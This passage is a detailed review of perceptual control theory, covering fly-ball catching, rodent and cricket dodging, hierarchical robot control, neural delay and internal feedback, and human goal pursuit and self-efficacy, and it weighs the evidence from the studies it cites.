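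The controlled variable remains uncertain, and a straight image path may just be a by-product of controlling something else. Marken's *The Frisbee Catching Simulation* shows that one control model produces image paths like those seen by both fielders and dogs chasing Frisbees. The two experiments disagree about optical acceleration, but Fink and his colleagues did not test the optical-velocity model, which would be hard to distinguish from Chapman's rule for many balls. Both experiments support continual adjustment, and the helicopter results give some reason to prefer optical velocity as the controlled variable.

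### Rats and crickets that dodge robbers

A rat often has to protect its food from another rat. The robber approaches the eater's head, and the eater swerves away. Earlier researchers thought that the eater chose the size of the swerve based on the robber's identity and the type of food, which affects how long it takes to eat. Bell (2013), in *Control in living systems*, a thesis supervised by Sergio Pellis, proposed that the eater instead maintains a certain distance between its own nose and the robber's. Bell argued that rats learn quickly, so robbers would soon anticipate a fixed swerve, yet they rarely get the food.

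Bell and Pellis filmed seven rats from below, each with a larger and a smaller cagemate, and measured about 36 dodges per rat. The dodger's turning angle correlated with the robber's angle (.449), but the distance between the two rats' noses hardly did (−.059). In every rat, that distance also varied less than the angle of the dodge.

The final distance depended on how far apart the animals were when the robber gave up, and very little on how far apart they were at the start. This suggests that rats adjust a dodge while making it. The type of food changed the distance at which rats began to dodge, and individual rats preferred different final distances. Bell interprets both as differences in the reference value, which a higher loop could set in PCT.

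Crickets are a harder test, because biologists had thought that insects' rapid defensive movements were ballistic, meaning that they can't be modified once begun. Crickets also hold food in their jaws, which leaves all six legs free, whereas rats hold it in their forepaws. Bell and colleagues paired hungry female field crickets and gave one of each pair a piece of cat food about 3 millimetres across. The crickets were about 2 centimetres long, and those that ran away covered between 0.9 and 31 centimetres. The cricket with the food dodged in all 67 approaches from the front and ran in 172 of 175 from the rear. In 281 of 282 encounters, it ended up facing away from the robber.

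Bell also wrote a simulation in which two rat-shaped agents moved round a circular arena. The defender stayed still until the robber came within a minimum distance, then moved partly at random until it was far enough away again. The program had no rule for dodging. The table compares the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for the animals and the simulation.

| | Final distance between heads | Defender's path | Robber's path |
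|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | .392 | .463 | .867 |
| Crickets, dodging | .341 | .452 | .759 |
| Crickets, running | .193 | .465 | .872 |
| Simulated agents | .267 | .471 | .560 |

The distance varies least in every row, as Bell predicted, but the control is much looser than in the tracking experiments. In rats and dodging crickets, the distance typically strays from its average by more than a third. Bell compares its variation with that of the animals' movements, whereas Powers's test would compare it with the variation expected without any resistance. A lack of correlation between the distance and the robber's movement doesn't establish good control, since Kennaway found near-zero correlations in loops that were controlling badly.

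The final distance also correlates with the length of the defender's own path, at .54 in rats and .70 in dodging crickets. If defenders held the distance constant, it shouldn't depend much on how far they moved. Bell explains the correlation by proposing that the animal first moves out to its preferred distance and then moves further to offset the robber's pursuit. This fits the measurements, which show the distance growing during an encounter. Defenders therefore seem to keep a minimum distance rather than a fixed one.

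The simulation shows that a minimum-distance rule is enough to produce roughly the right pattern. Bell concedes that this is trivial in some ways, because the program contained the rule, but still takes the match as strong evidence that the animals use it. That goes too far, because no alternative rule was simulated, such as one where the animal predicts the robber's next move. Only 20 simulated encounters were suitable for analysis, and in those the distance correlated .288 with the robber's path. That is not significantly different from zero, but with so few encounters, the test could have missed a real relationship.

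Bell's analysis of older films is more persuasive. Rats without whiskers, rats without whiskers or sight, and rats raised in isolation all still matched the robber's movements, with correlations of .74 to .82 between the two paths. The isolated rats kept a larger distance than normal. The blind rats seemed to start dodging later, but that result is partly circular because the films were poorly labelled and Bell identified the blind rats by comparing their starting distances with published values.

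There is good evidence that rats and crickets adjust their dodges as they go, but weaker evidence that they control this exact distance. If they do, distance plays the same role for them as optical acceleration does for the fielder. A rat that responded only when it felt the food being pulled away would usually be too late. By keeping the robber at a distance, the rat can correct an error before it loses the food.

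### A planner that behaves like a feedback loop

Some people still think that good fielders predict where the ball will land. According to *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, Chodosh and colleagues think a fielder such as the baseball star Willie Mays looks at the ball, works out the landing spot, runs there at full speed and waits.

*Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) gives the strongest argument against inferring a feedback loop from fielders' behaviour. Its simulated fielder has a world model of the ball's flight and of its own running. At each step it searches for the sequence of movements and changes of gaze with the lowest expected cost, where the costs are missing the ball, being uncertain about it and using energy. It carries out the first action, looks again and replans. The fielder also reacts after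 a delay, sees the ball less precisely away from the centre of its gaze, and runs more slowly backwards than forwards. *Catching fly balls* (Kistemaker, Faber and Beek, 2009) had criticised earlier studies of Chapman's rule for ignoring the delay and the fielder's own acceleration.

Belousov and colleagues first used a ball that flew 15 metres in 3 seconds, with the fielder starting about 6 metres from the landing point. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, the bearing stayed within about 5 degrees, and the ball's image followed a nearly straight line. The planner reproduced all the proposed running rules at once, with about the same precision as people, although its objective function included none of them.

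They then sent the ball over the fielder's head, too far to reach in time by running backwards. The planner turned its back on the ball, sprinted, then turned round again to watch the ball while running sideways. The running rules no longer described its behaviour, even after it had turned round. It ran straight for the predicted landing point when its predictions were reliable and its reactions slow, but repeatedly turned to look when its predictions were poor.

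So the best policy depends partly on how much time there is. An outfielder has about 3 seconds and a reaction time of about 0.2 seconds, so he has time to keep watching and correcting. The catcher behind the batter may have only a fraction of a second, and has to rely much more on prediction. The best policy also depends on what is penalized. In *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026), an agent penalized only for effort does best to head straight for the predicted meeting point. Adding a penalty for being far from the target during the pursuit shifts the best policy towards chasing the target's current position.

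This makes it very hard to infer the mechanism from a successful catch. A fielder who cancels optical acceleration and a planner who keeps replanning can run the same path. The planner might even pass Powers's test, because if a gust moved the ball, the planner would replan and the image might soon be rising steadily again. The test can show what a system keeps stable, but not whether it uses a model to do so.

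Belousov and colleagues describe their account as a computational-level explanation, meaning that it identifies the best solution to the problem without showing how a brain finds it. The simulation shows that planning could produce the behaviour, but it does not show that fielders plan. People might well have learned Chapman's rule because it is close to optimal when they can see the ball.

We need cases where the theories predict different behaviour to tell them apart. Fink, Foo and Warren's altered balls are good evidence against a single early prediction, but weaker evidence against a prediction that the fielder keeps updating. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) tested the second kind of prediction by changing gravity.

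In their model, the fielder estimates the remaining flight time from what he sees. If a ball of known diameter s covers a small angle θ in his view, its distance is about s/θ. Multiplying this distance by the rate at which the elevation angle rises at launch gives the ball's upward speed. The flight time is twice the upward speed divided by g. Similar calculations give the landing point relative to the fielder. He keeps repeating the calculations and adjusts his speed to get there in time.

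Eleven people wearing headsets ran to meet virtual balls launched from 40 metres away, under normal gravity or gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker. Each ball disappeared after nine-tenths of its flight. When gravity was stronger, people's paths bent further away from the ball's, as the predictive model implies if they gave some weight to normal gravity. A model in which people run to cancel the ball's optical acceleration got this pattern wrong, even with extra adjustable parameters. Both models fit running speeds well (the predictive model explained 98 per cent of the variation and the other 94 to 96 per cent), so the changes in gravity were needed to tell them apart.

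This is the best evidence here that fielders use a world model, though it isn't decisive. Aguado and López-Moliner did not test Marken's optical-velocity model. They say their model is nearly indistinguishable from Chapman's rule when gravity is normal, as in Fink's experiment, but a ball on an impossible path ought to mislead someone who assumes normal gravity.

Even if they are right, the fielder they describe is still a feedback loop. His perceptual signal is the predicted gap between himself and the landing point, and he runs to close it. The prediction happens inside the perceptual function, and he doesn't search through alternative actions. The case for search is strongest when the fielder turns his back on the ball, because he has to lose sight of it for a while to run faster. Even then, an experienced player may have learned when to turn, without needing to compare the options during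 the play.

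## Moving limbs and walking robots

Stretching a muscle triggers a spinal reflex that contracts it, which resists any push that would displace the limb. In Powers's account, the brain moves the limb by changing this reflex's reference value rather than overpowering the reflex, as when the soldier's arm followed the helicopter.

The physiologist Anatol Feldman gave a similar explanation. In his equilibrium-point hypothesis, muscles and spinal reflexes together act like a damped spring, and the brain moves a joint by shifting the point where the spring comes to rest.

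### Two loops and one mass

Suppose a hand with a mass of one unit slides along a line. An upper loop with gain k senses the hand's position x and has a reference position r. Its only output is a desired velocity, k(r − x), which becomes the reference for a lower loop. The lower loop, with gain g, senses the actual velocity v and applies a force of g(desired velocity − v) to the hand.

For a unit mass, acceleration equals force. Writing x' for velocity and x'' for acceleration, we get x'' = g(k(r − x) − x'), or

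x'' + gx' + gkx = gkr

This is also the equation for a weight on a spring with friction, where the spring's stiffness is gk and the friction is g. The hand overshoots and oscillates if the damping ratio, ½√(g/k), is below 1, and otherwise settles without overshooting.

The table compares two systems that have the same gains the other way round.

| | g = 20, k = 2 | g = 2, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement under a steady push of 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
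| Damping ratio | 1.58 | 0.16 |
| When r jumps from 0 to 1 | Hand reaches 0.95 in 1.4 seconds and doesn't overshoot | Hand overshoots to 1.6 and is still 8 per cent off after 2.5 seconds |

The two systems resist a steady push equally well. When the hand is at rest, v is zero and the force is gk times the position error. Since gk is 40 in both cases, an error of 0.2 produces the 8 units needed to balance the push.

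The two systems bring the hand to the target differently. In the first system, the lower loop corrects velocity errors in about a twentieth of a second, while the upper loop takes about half a second to correct position errors. The hand therefore reaches each desired velocity before the upper loop has changed it much. The second system reverses these speeds. The upper loop cuts the desired velocity as the hand nears the target, but the lower loop is too slow to brake the hand in time. The damping ratio reaches 1 when g equals 4k, so the lower loop must be at least four times as fast as the upper one to prevent overshoot.

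If the upper loop set the force directly, the hand would swing for ever, like a weight on a frictionless spring. But a single controller that applied a force of gk(r − x) − gv would move the hand exactly as the two loops do, so layering adds no ability in this case. It does make the system easier to extend, because we can put a different loop on top, such as one that uses vision, without rebuilding the one below.

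### Slower perceptions at higher levels

Marken (1991), in *The Hierarchical Behavior of Perception*, gives a more general reason why lower loops must be faster. A higher loop can't produce a complex result before the lower loops have produced its parts. For example, a typist can't finish the word "hello" before pressing the keys for all its letters.

Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, looked for the same ordering in perception. Students watched a shape jump around a circular path on a screen and change size. They had to keep the shape a circle, keep it moving clockwise, or keep its sizes in the order small, medium, large. A computer disturbed all three at random, and students corrected the disturbances by pressing a mouse button. Each frame of the animation lasted between 50 and 450 milliseconds.

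The 14 students whose results were analysed controlled shape better than direction at the fastest rate, and direction better than order. Control of order improved significantly only when frames lengthened from 200 to 450 milliseconds. The action was the same button press each time, so the extra time must have gone into perceiving the change.

Part of the difference comes from the display, since one frame can show a shape but showing a direction or an order takes at least two. That doesn't explain why order was harder than direction, though. The experiment supports the claim that complex perceptions take longer, but many theories without a control hierarchy would also predict that.

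### Coordinated hands and a robot arm

PCT attributes coordination to control of a shared result, whereas psychologists often explain it by motor programs or by linkages that make muscles act as a unit. In Marken's experiment with two game paddles, people kept the distances between three cursors constant, so each hand's movements depended on disturbances to the other cursors as well as its own. *The PCT Model of Bimanual Coordination* simulates another example, in which people turned two handles to keep two flags circling symmetrically. The left flag turned as far as its handle, but the right flag turned only three-quarters as far as its own, so people kept the flags symmetrical by making four turns with the right hand for every three with the left.

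In *Degrees of Freedom in Behavior*, people controlled a cursor that could move in two dimensions. The experimenter could vary the disturbances so that people moved along a single line, as though the two dimensions were linked. But a disturbance in one dimension didn't produce a response in the other unless the task connected them. This suggests that at least some apparent linkages come from the task.

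Powers applied the same idea to simulated arms. His first had three degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), with modelled muscles and binocular vision. His second had 14, with more realistic proportions and joint limits but no muscles. Neither used inverse kinematics (calculating the joint angles that would put the hand in a given place). But the simulations left out friction, noise and realistic delays, which are much of what makes real arms hard to control.

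In *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin (2021) built a physical version with four motorised joints, cheap sensors and a pen. Four lower loops control the hand's sideways position, its reach from the shoulder, its height and its angle. Four upper loops control the pen's pressure and angle and the position of a green marker in an overhead camera's image. The lower loops run 200 times a second with a delay of 5 to 10 milliseconds, while the upper loops run 30 times a second with a delay of 180 to 190 milliseconds.

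The arm's visual behaviour closely fits the equation for the sliding hand, with a delay added. The fitted values correspond to a g of 27.5 and a k of about 1.5, which puts the arm well within the safe range given by the fourfold rule.

Matić and colleagues then changed the arm and its surroundings without changing the program. First they locked the wrist. The error in reach normally drives the shoulder, elbow and wrist motors together. With the wrist locked, the shoulder and elbow compensated, and the arm's reach was nearly the same as before. The arm could no longer control the pen's angle, which depends on the wrist.

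Next they attached a 12-centimetre piece of plastic to the hand and moved the marker to its far end. The arm tracked the target with this tool straight away, because the visual loops act on the distance between marker and target, regardless of what lies between the shoulder and the marker. It also tracked the target when they tilted the writing surface by 30 degrees.

Turning the camera by 30 degrees brought the arm close to the limit of what it could tolerate. A correction that is 30 degrees off still moves the marker nearer the target. A correction 90 degrees off would move the marker sideways, and a larger error would drive it away, as the reversed handle did in the tracking experiment. The arm can tolerate moderate misalignment between its sensors and its movements, but it cannot detect when the misalignment is large.

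Some of the arm's lifelike features are less impressive than they look. People drawing an ellipse slow down in the tight curves according to a regular formula, which some researchers attribute to planning for smoothness. The arm also began to follow this formula when its target moved quickly round an ellipse at constant speed, but it did so because it couldn't keep up. Its ellipse shrank to about a third of the intended size, whereas people keep the shape.

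The designers chose the variables, supplied the lengths of the arm's segments and tuned the gains by trial and error. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that human arms control the same variables. But the arm does show that a system can compensate for a lost joint without choosing a new plan.

### A robot that walks over rocks

*Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control* (Barter and Yin, 2021) extends the approach to a four-legged robot with three joints in each leg and four levels of control.

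| Level | What the loops sense | What their outputs set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Direction and distance of the target | Desired heading and forward position of the trunk |
| 3 | Position and tilt of the trunk, position of each foot | Desired turning speeds of the joints |
| 2 | Turning speed of each joint | Desired torque (twisting force) |
| 1 | Torque at each joint | Commands to the motors |

Suppose the target is to the robot's left. The error in direction gradually changes the desired heading of the trunk. The heading error then changes the desired speeds of the joints in whichever legs are on the ground, and the difference between each joint's desired and actual speed sets its torque. If a rock tips the body at the same time, the loops for pitch and roll add corrections to the same desired speeds.

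For stepping, each leg also has a burst generator, a small circuit that switches control of the leg from the trunk's loops to the foot's loops. It raises the foot's reference height, then lowers it until a sensor detects the ground. Diagonally opposite legs step together, and when they land, the other pair lifts.

In tests, a foot stayed nearly still in space while an experimenter tipped the body, and the trunk stayed nearly level on a tilting platform. When the researchers switched off the pitch loop while the robot walked on the spot, its pitch drifted, then recovered when they switched the loop back on. The robot also recovered from shoves to its side. It had no cameras and estimated its position from the movement of its planted legs, but Barter and Yin report that it reached its targets reliably when it pursued 46 across piled rocks and 54 across loose ones. It walked at only about 8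 centimetres a second, which they attribute to cheap motors.

They say that the robot needs no training, no internal model of its body and no explicit kinematics. The first claim is true, but the other two are too strong. The robot uses trigonometry and the known lengths of its limbs to work out where its feet and trunk are, a calculation called forward kinematics. Another component adjusts the gains for posture, because the same joint movement raises the trunk by a different amount when the robot is crouching than when it is standing tall. The designers put a good deal of knowledge about the body into the loops, but the robot has no model for predicting the effect of a given command.

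Barter and Yin also argue that controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, are effectively open-loop and cope badly with disturbances. But a trained policy that keeps receiving observations while it acts is part of a closed loop. Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019), in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, describe a simulated humanoid that learned to run obstacle courses this way and was robust to random terrain and interference from a person. The walking robot is good evidence that layered feedback can work over rough ground without training, but Barter and Yin did not compare it directly with a trained controller, so it doesn't show that training fails.

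### Overriding a layer or working through it

Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture also stacks simple controllers without a central planner. A designer first builds a layer that can work alone, such as one for walking forwards, and then adds layers above it. A higher layer acts by overriding the layers below it, whereas a higher loop in PCT gives the loops below it new references.

In the PCT arrangement, the upper layer doesn't have to solve the lower layer's problems. An avoidance layer that takes over the legs on rough ground has to keep the robot upright as well as turn it, whereas one that only changes the heading leaves balance to the lower loops, which keep running. Overriding has an advantage when two layers issue conflicting commands, because one command takes effect, while references that are added together may cancel out.

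The distinction is less sharp in practice. Merel and colleagues describe subsumption as higher layers modulating lower ones that can already function by themselves. The walking robot also uses both methods. Its trunk loops work through the joint loops, but its burst generators switch a leg from one set of loops to another.

In animals, the lower layers seem able to do a lot on their own. Matić and colleagues cite experiments in which cats with severed spinal cords learned to walk on a treadmill. Rats with damage to the motor cortex could still move in a stable environment but not in a rapidly changing one. These findings fit any theory with semi-independent layers. The cats' walking is slightly hard to explain with a pure version of PCT, because a position loop with a constant reference would hold the limb still. Something in the spinal cord has to supply the rhythm, as the burst generators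 do for the robot.

### Looking for reference signals in the brain

If PCT is right, some neurons should carry reference signals. Henry Yin's laboratory has looked for them in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement. Barter and Yin write that activity in the substantia nigra pars reticulata, an output region of the basal ganglia, correlates strongly and continuously with the position of a moving animal's head. Activity in the nearby ventral tegmental area, they write, correlates with the head's orientation in three dimensions. They suggest that these signals could be references for lower-level loops that control posture, and note that the robot's reference signals track its body position in the same way.

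In the most familiar account, the basal ganglia select actions by holding most movements back and releasing the chosen one. If their output only opened or closed a gate, we would not expect a signal that varies smoothly with head position. But the signal could still be a motor command that varies with the size of the movement, or it could encode where the head is.

Correlation alone can't show whether a neuron carries the perception of head position or the reference for it. In PCT, a good control system keeps the two close together, so either signal will correlate with the head's actual position. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to push the head away from where the animal is holding it. A perceptual signal should change at once, while a reference should stay the same unless a higher loop responds to the push.

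Stimulating neurons is another way to test the idea. The LessWrong post *Behavior* recounts an experiment that Powers discussed, in which stimulating the same place in a cat's brain made the cat move sometimes one way and sometimes the other. If the stimulation sets a reference position, the direction should depend on where the cat starts, whereas the result is puzzling if the stimulation commands a movement. This prediction is more specific than a correlation and gives better evidence for reference signals in the brain, though it doesn't establish Powers's whole hierarchy.

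### The problem of delay

The robot arm took about 1.45 seconds to reach any distance from 4 to 16 centimetres. People take between 0.18 and 0.58 seconds over comparable distances, depending on how accurate they have to be. Visual information takes at least 0.1 seconds to affect the hand, so in the fastest reaches, nothing the person sees after the first 0.08 seconds can affect the movement.

For this reason, many researchers think that fast movement needs feedforward commands, which the brain works out in advance and sends without waiting for feedback. An inverse model would calculate the command that produces a desired result. A forward model would predict the result of a command, so the brain could estimate where the hand is now instead of relying on delayed visual feedback. Optimal feedback control combines these internal models with continual correction. Merel and colleagues describe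 it as the dominant theory of voluntary movement among neuroscientists. According to this theory, the brain chooses movements that minimise a cost function and corrects errors only where they matter to the task. The theory can also explain the robot arm's response to a blocked wrist, since the joint angles don't matter if the hand reaches its target.

Defenders of PCT reply that a loop with delay can still be stable if its output is slow enough, as with the car on the hill. Barter and Yin add that in a hierarchy, quick loops near the muscles handle sudden disturbances, so the slower loops above them rarely have to. Matić and colleagues argue that unpredictable disturbances would spoil the predictions of a forward model that used only the motor command. That is true, but the forward models in optimal feedback control also use the delayed sensory signals to correct their predictions.

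Fast lower loops help with fast reaching because, when the upper loop suddenly changes the reference for the felt position of the hand, they can act on it without waiting for vision. But for the reach to be fast, the new reference has to be right the first time. The robot arm finds it by adjusting the lower references until the marker reaches the target, which is partly why it is slow. To reach quickly and accurately, a person seems to need a learned mapping from where an object appears to be to how the arm would feel when the hand is there. This mapping would be a feedforward element inside the hierarchy.

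Li, Sarma and colleagues (2023), in *Internal feedback in the cortical perception–action loop enables fast and accurate behavior*, show mathematically what delay costs. In the simplest version of their model, a hand tracks a moving object, and x(t) is the distance between them at step t:

x(t + 1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here u is the action, w is an unpredictable disturbance from the object, and a is the factor by which an uncorrected error grows at each step. With no delay, the best controller sets u to −ax(t) without using prediction, and this cancels everything except the newest disturbance.

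Li and colleagues compare two controllers that receive each error one step late. One only multiplies the late error by −a²/4, while the other has internal feedback, a signal running back from the action side towards the senses. The table shows the errors after a single disturbance of 1, when a is 1.5.

| Steps after the disturbance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
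| Delay, with internal feedback | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay, without internal feedback | 1 | 1.5 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.58 |

Internal feedback prevents the controller from correcting the same disturbance twice. When the second late report arrives, it still contains the disturbance, although a correction is already under way. The internal signal subtracts the part of each report that was predictable from the previous one, so the controller responds only to what is new, allowing for its growth over two steps. Without internal feedback, tracking gets worse as a rises, and once a reaches 2, meaning errors double at each step, no gain can keep the system stable.

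The subtraction requires a value for a, so the controller contains a very small world model. It calculates one action and takes it, without searching. In this respect it resembles the fielder who predicts the landing point and runs to close the gap. PCT could accommodate this controller by building the prediction into the perceptual function, but its proponents could then no longer claim that feedback makes prediction unnecessary.

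This matters more when errors grow further before the senses detect them. The walking robot moves slowly and keeps its centre of gravity above its feet, so it has time to correct a stumble. A robot balancing on two wheels has a harder task because any tilt grows on its own, but a plain feedback loop can still keep it upright if its sensors and motors are quick enough. A sprinting animal with slow nerves can tolerate less delay.

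Li and colleagues also note that far more neurons run from the primary visual cortex back to its relay station in the thalamus than run forwards, and that signals related to movement appear in visual areas. Internal feedback would explain both. However, their proof concerns idealised linear systems and doesn't establish that these pathways carry predictions of this kind.

### How active inference differs

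Active inference explains control through prediction, but its account of control near the muscles closely resembles PCT. To move a hand to a cup, the brain predicts the sensations of the hand being there, and reflexes remove the difference between predicted and actual sensation. The prediction serves as a reference value. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* describes regulation of the body's internal state in the same way, with prior beliefs defining the set points of reflexes. It cites Powers for the idea that these set points form a hierarchy. In an emergency, for example, the brain may raise the set point for blood pressure to protect the body as a whole.

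The theories diverge at higher levels. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* describes an agent that responds to sensory input only indirectly, by using it to correct its beliefs about the world. The agent uses a forward model to predict how the world would change under different actions. Its goal is a probability distribution over states it prefers, whereas a PCT loop has a single reference value. It searches a tree of possible futures and scores them by how good they would be and how much it would learn from them. It then picks an action with low expected surprise, where "surprise" covers both unexpected and unwanted outcomes.

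An active inference agent uses a world model to search for actions. If it were looking for keys in a dark room, it might switch on the light first because it predicts that seeing the room will reduce its uncertainty. A PCT agent could do the same if it had a loop that controlled how well it could see, or a program that included turning on the light. But a person or a learning process would need to have created that loop or program beforehand, whereas the active inference agent can work out the value of the light from its model.

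The agent's extra flexibility requires a good enough model and time to compare futures, while the robot arm only had to keep reducing its errors when its wrist stopped working. Both theories could also be right about different levels, with an agent searching for a goal at the top and feedback loops carrying it out below.

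## Human goals: work, study and bodily needs

Psychologists have usually had to add something to PCT when applying it to goals like a student's target grade for an exam. The student chose the grade herself. Unlike a fielder, who removes his error within seconds and has nothing else to do in the meantime, she may fall short of her goal for months, and she also has essays to write, friends to see and meals to eat.

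### Why progress feels good

From 1981, the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier developed the version of the theory that other psychologists know best. They kept Powers's loops and hierarchy, and in 1990 they added a second loop that measures how quickly the first loop's error is shrinking and compares that speed with a reference speed. The person feels good when progress is faster than the reference and bad when it is slower.

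Suppose the student wants 80 marks, her practice papers put her at 50, and she has six weeks left, so she needs to gain 5 marks a week. Carver and Scheier would expect her to feel pleased if she gains 8 in the first week, although she is still 22 marks short, and frustrated if she later gains only 1 in a week, although that leaves her just 4 short. Powers's followers connect bad feelings more closely with the error itself. *The Take Control Course* describes negative emotions as arising from error and lasting until it is corrected, so on a simple reading she should feel worse in the first week than in the later one. In experiments by Christopher Hsee and Robert Abelson, people reported more satisfaction when an outcome was improving faster, which favours Carver and Scheier.

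The second loop also implies that people coast. A student who is ahead of schedule would ease off, as cruise control does downhill. Easing off makes sense for someone who needs the time for other things, though it would be odd for someone with only one goal.

Carver and Scheier also changed how the hierarchy works. In PCT all the levels operate at once. Watkins (2011), in *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders*, explains that in their version the level a person is attending to directs behavior, so someone absorbed in a routine may act for a while without reference to any higher goal. They also explain avoidance differently. Higgins (1998) notes that they distinguish positive reference values, which people try to reach, from negative ones, which people try to get away from. A loop that enlarged its error without limit would run away, as the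 tracking model did when Marken and Powers reversed the handle. PCT can explain avoidance without such a loop, as it does for the rat that keeps a minimum distance from a robber.

### Confidence and effort

The student can't perceive her June grade in May, but she can estimate the grade she would get if she took the exam today. If her goal is 80 and her estimate is 10 marks too high, she will stop revising when she is really at 70, just as the driver with the faulty speedometer settles at the wrong speed. PCT therefore predicts that someone who becomes more confident without becoming more able will try less hard and do worse.

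Powers made this prediction in 1991, according to *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance* (Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues, 2002). Hundreds of studies had linked self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to do a task, to better performance. Vancouver's group used Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden pattern of colours from feedback on each guess. According to LearnLab's *Overconfidence in Self-Efficacy*, students played it repeatedly, with a new pattern each time, and rated their confidence by the number of tries they expected to need.

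In the first of the 2002 studies, the researchers raised the confidence of 43 out of 87 students, who then did worse in the next game. In the second, 104 students made more logical errors when they were more confident, meaning that they used earlier feedback less well. In *Response to Bandura*, Vancouver explains that players have a subgoal of thinking each move through, and a confident player feels sooner that she has met it.

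Players who were more confident on average also performed better on average, with a correlation of .54, because good players know that they are good. This is compatible with the negative effect, which appears when each player's more confident games are compared with that same player's less confident ones. The negative effect is small, as Vancouver says he always expected. One experiment changed people's confidence through the order of easy and hard practice problems. The order explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in their performance, but this was a weak test because it explained only 3.6 per cent of the variation in their confidence.

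In *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, Vancouver and Kendall (2006) asked students, about two days before each of several real exams, what grade they would get if they took it immediately. Students planned to study less when their estimate was higher. The negative effect of higher estimates on actual grades was barely significant (p = .046), and newer software gave p = .051 with the same estimated effect size. Vancouver replied that he had not expected to find an effect on grades, because students would have to misjudge their progress badly for it to show. The evidence that confidence reduces planned effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers grades.

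Albert Bandura introduced the concept of self-efficacy in his social cognitive theory, which holds that people's beliefs about their abilities help drive what they attempt and achieve. He and Edwin Locke, a leading researcher on goal-setting, rejected Vancouver's conclusions in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003). They cited nine meta-analyses in which higher self-efficacy was associated with better performance. They also argued that Mastermind was largely a guessing game, but some players consistently did better than others, which would not happen if the game were pure luck.

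The meta-analyses are less decisive than they look, because ability can raise both confidence and performance. Vancouver notes that the relationship between the two typically becomes negligible when researchers control for past performance. Bandura replies that confidence contributed to past performance too, so controlling for past performance removes part of confidence's effect. Vancouver accepts that this could be right, which is why he prefers to compare people with themselves. Experiments that change confidence directly also avoid the problem. In one that compared different people, Vancouver and Gullekson found that higher confidence reduced motivation and the quality of work on each task but increased the number of tasks people took on.

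### Setting a harder goal

Bandura and Locke's most interesting objection concerns where goals come from. A runner who reaches her goal of finishing 10 kilometres in 50 minutes has no error left to reduce, and she often responds by aiming for 48. Bandura and Locke accept that people then work to reduce the gap, but the runner created that gap herself. A system that only reduced errors would have no reason to create one, and it could also reach zero error by aiming for 55 minutes.

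In the experiment reported in *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation*, participants repeatedly chose how many problems to do on each of four intellectual tasks. They quite often set goals above their past performance, even after long experience of the tasks. This counts against a control theory in which goals settle at what people have already achieved.

Control theorists reply that a higher loop raised the reference. Suppose the runner wants to keep improving by about a minute every two months. Once she reaches 50 minutes, holding that time would leave an error in the higher loop, and aiming for 48 reduces it. She also can't remove the lower loop's error by aiming for 55, because that loop doesn't set its own reference.

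This explanation works, but it could explain any change of goal. If she had chosen 55 minutes, we could say a higher loop was controlling her free time. Powers's tracking exercise had the same weakness when he inferred the changing reference from the movements it was meant to explain.

We can test the reply by naming the higher variable beforehand and disturbing it. If the runner controls her rate of improvement, faster shoes that take two minutes off her time should make her less ambitious for a while. If she runs to stay ahead of a rival, the shoes should matter less than news of the rival's latest time. Bandura and Locke would expect the sudden success to raise her confidence and encourage a harder goal. Vancouver also thinks that confidence makes people more willing to accept hard goals, so the experimenter would have to measure confidence separately.

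Vancouver's group assigned harder goals to some Mastermind players, and they performed better. This shows that a higher reference can increase effort, as both theories predict, but not what sets the reference when nobody assigns it. *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory* points to another problem with the comparison to machines. In a thermostat, a deviation is just a signal, but in a person it includes awareness of the gap and a desire to close it. PCT can treat the strength of that desire as gain, but then it has to explain why gain is higher for some goals than for others.

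### Several goals and one deadline

Effort spent on one goal often can't go toward another, so a theory of human goals also has to explain how people divide their time. Jeffrey Vancouver, Justin Weinhardt and Aaron Schmidt published a formal model in 2010 of how people pursue several goals under a deadline. It builds on feedback loops but adds an estimate of whether each goal is still achievable.

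In a simplified version, a student has an essay that needs 6 more hours of work and a problem set that needs 2. Her error on each task is the number of hours of work left. Her expectancy is her estimated chance of finishing the task if she works on it alone. It is one half when the time left equals the time needed, and it rises steeply with more time and falls steeply with less. The formula is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the time left minus the time needed, in hours. She works on whichever task has the higher product of error and expectancy. The table shows the products at three points in time, assuming that interruptions have kept her from doing any work.

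| Hours until the deadline | Essay | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 × 0.98 = 5.9 | 2 × 1.00 = 2.0 |
| 5 | 6 × 0.27 = 1.6 | 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 |
| 3 | 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 | 2 × 0.73 = 1.5 |

While she has plenty of time, she works on the essay because it is further from completion. With 5 hours left, she switches to the problem set because she can still finish it. If she had always worked on the task with the larger error, she would have stayed with the essay and finished neither. The published model reproduced a similar switch in an experiment by Schmidt and Richard DeShon, where people first favoured the task they were further behind on and later the one they were more likely to complete.

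The model also suggests why confidence can reduce effort on a goal that already looked achievable but increase it on one that looked out of reach. If the student comes to believe that the essay will take only 3 hours, its product falls from 5.9 to 3.0 when she has 10 hours left, so she gives it less priority. When she has 5 hours left, the product rises from 1.6 to 2.6, and she takes up an essay she would otherwise have abandoned. Beck and Schmidt (2018), in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, argue from two experiments that both patterns can be part of a sensible division of resources.

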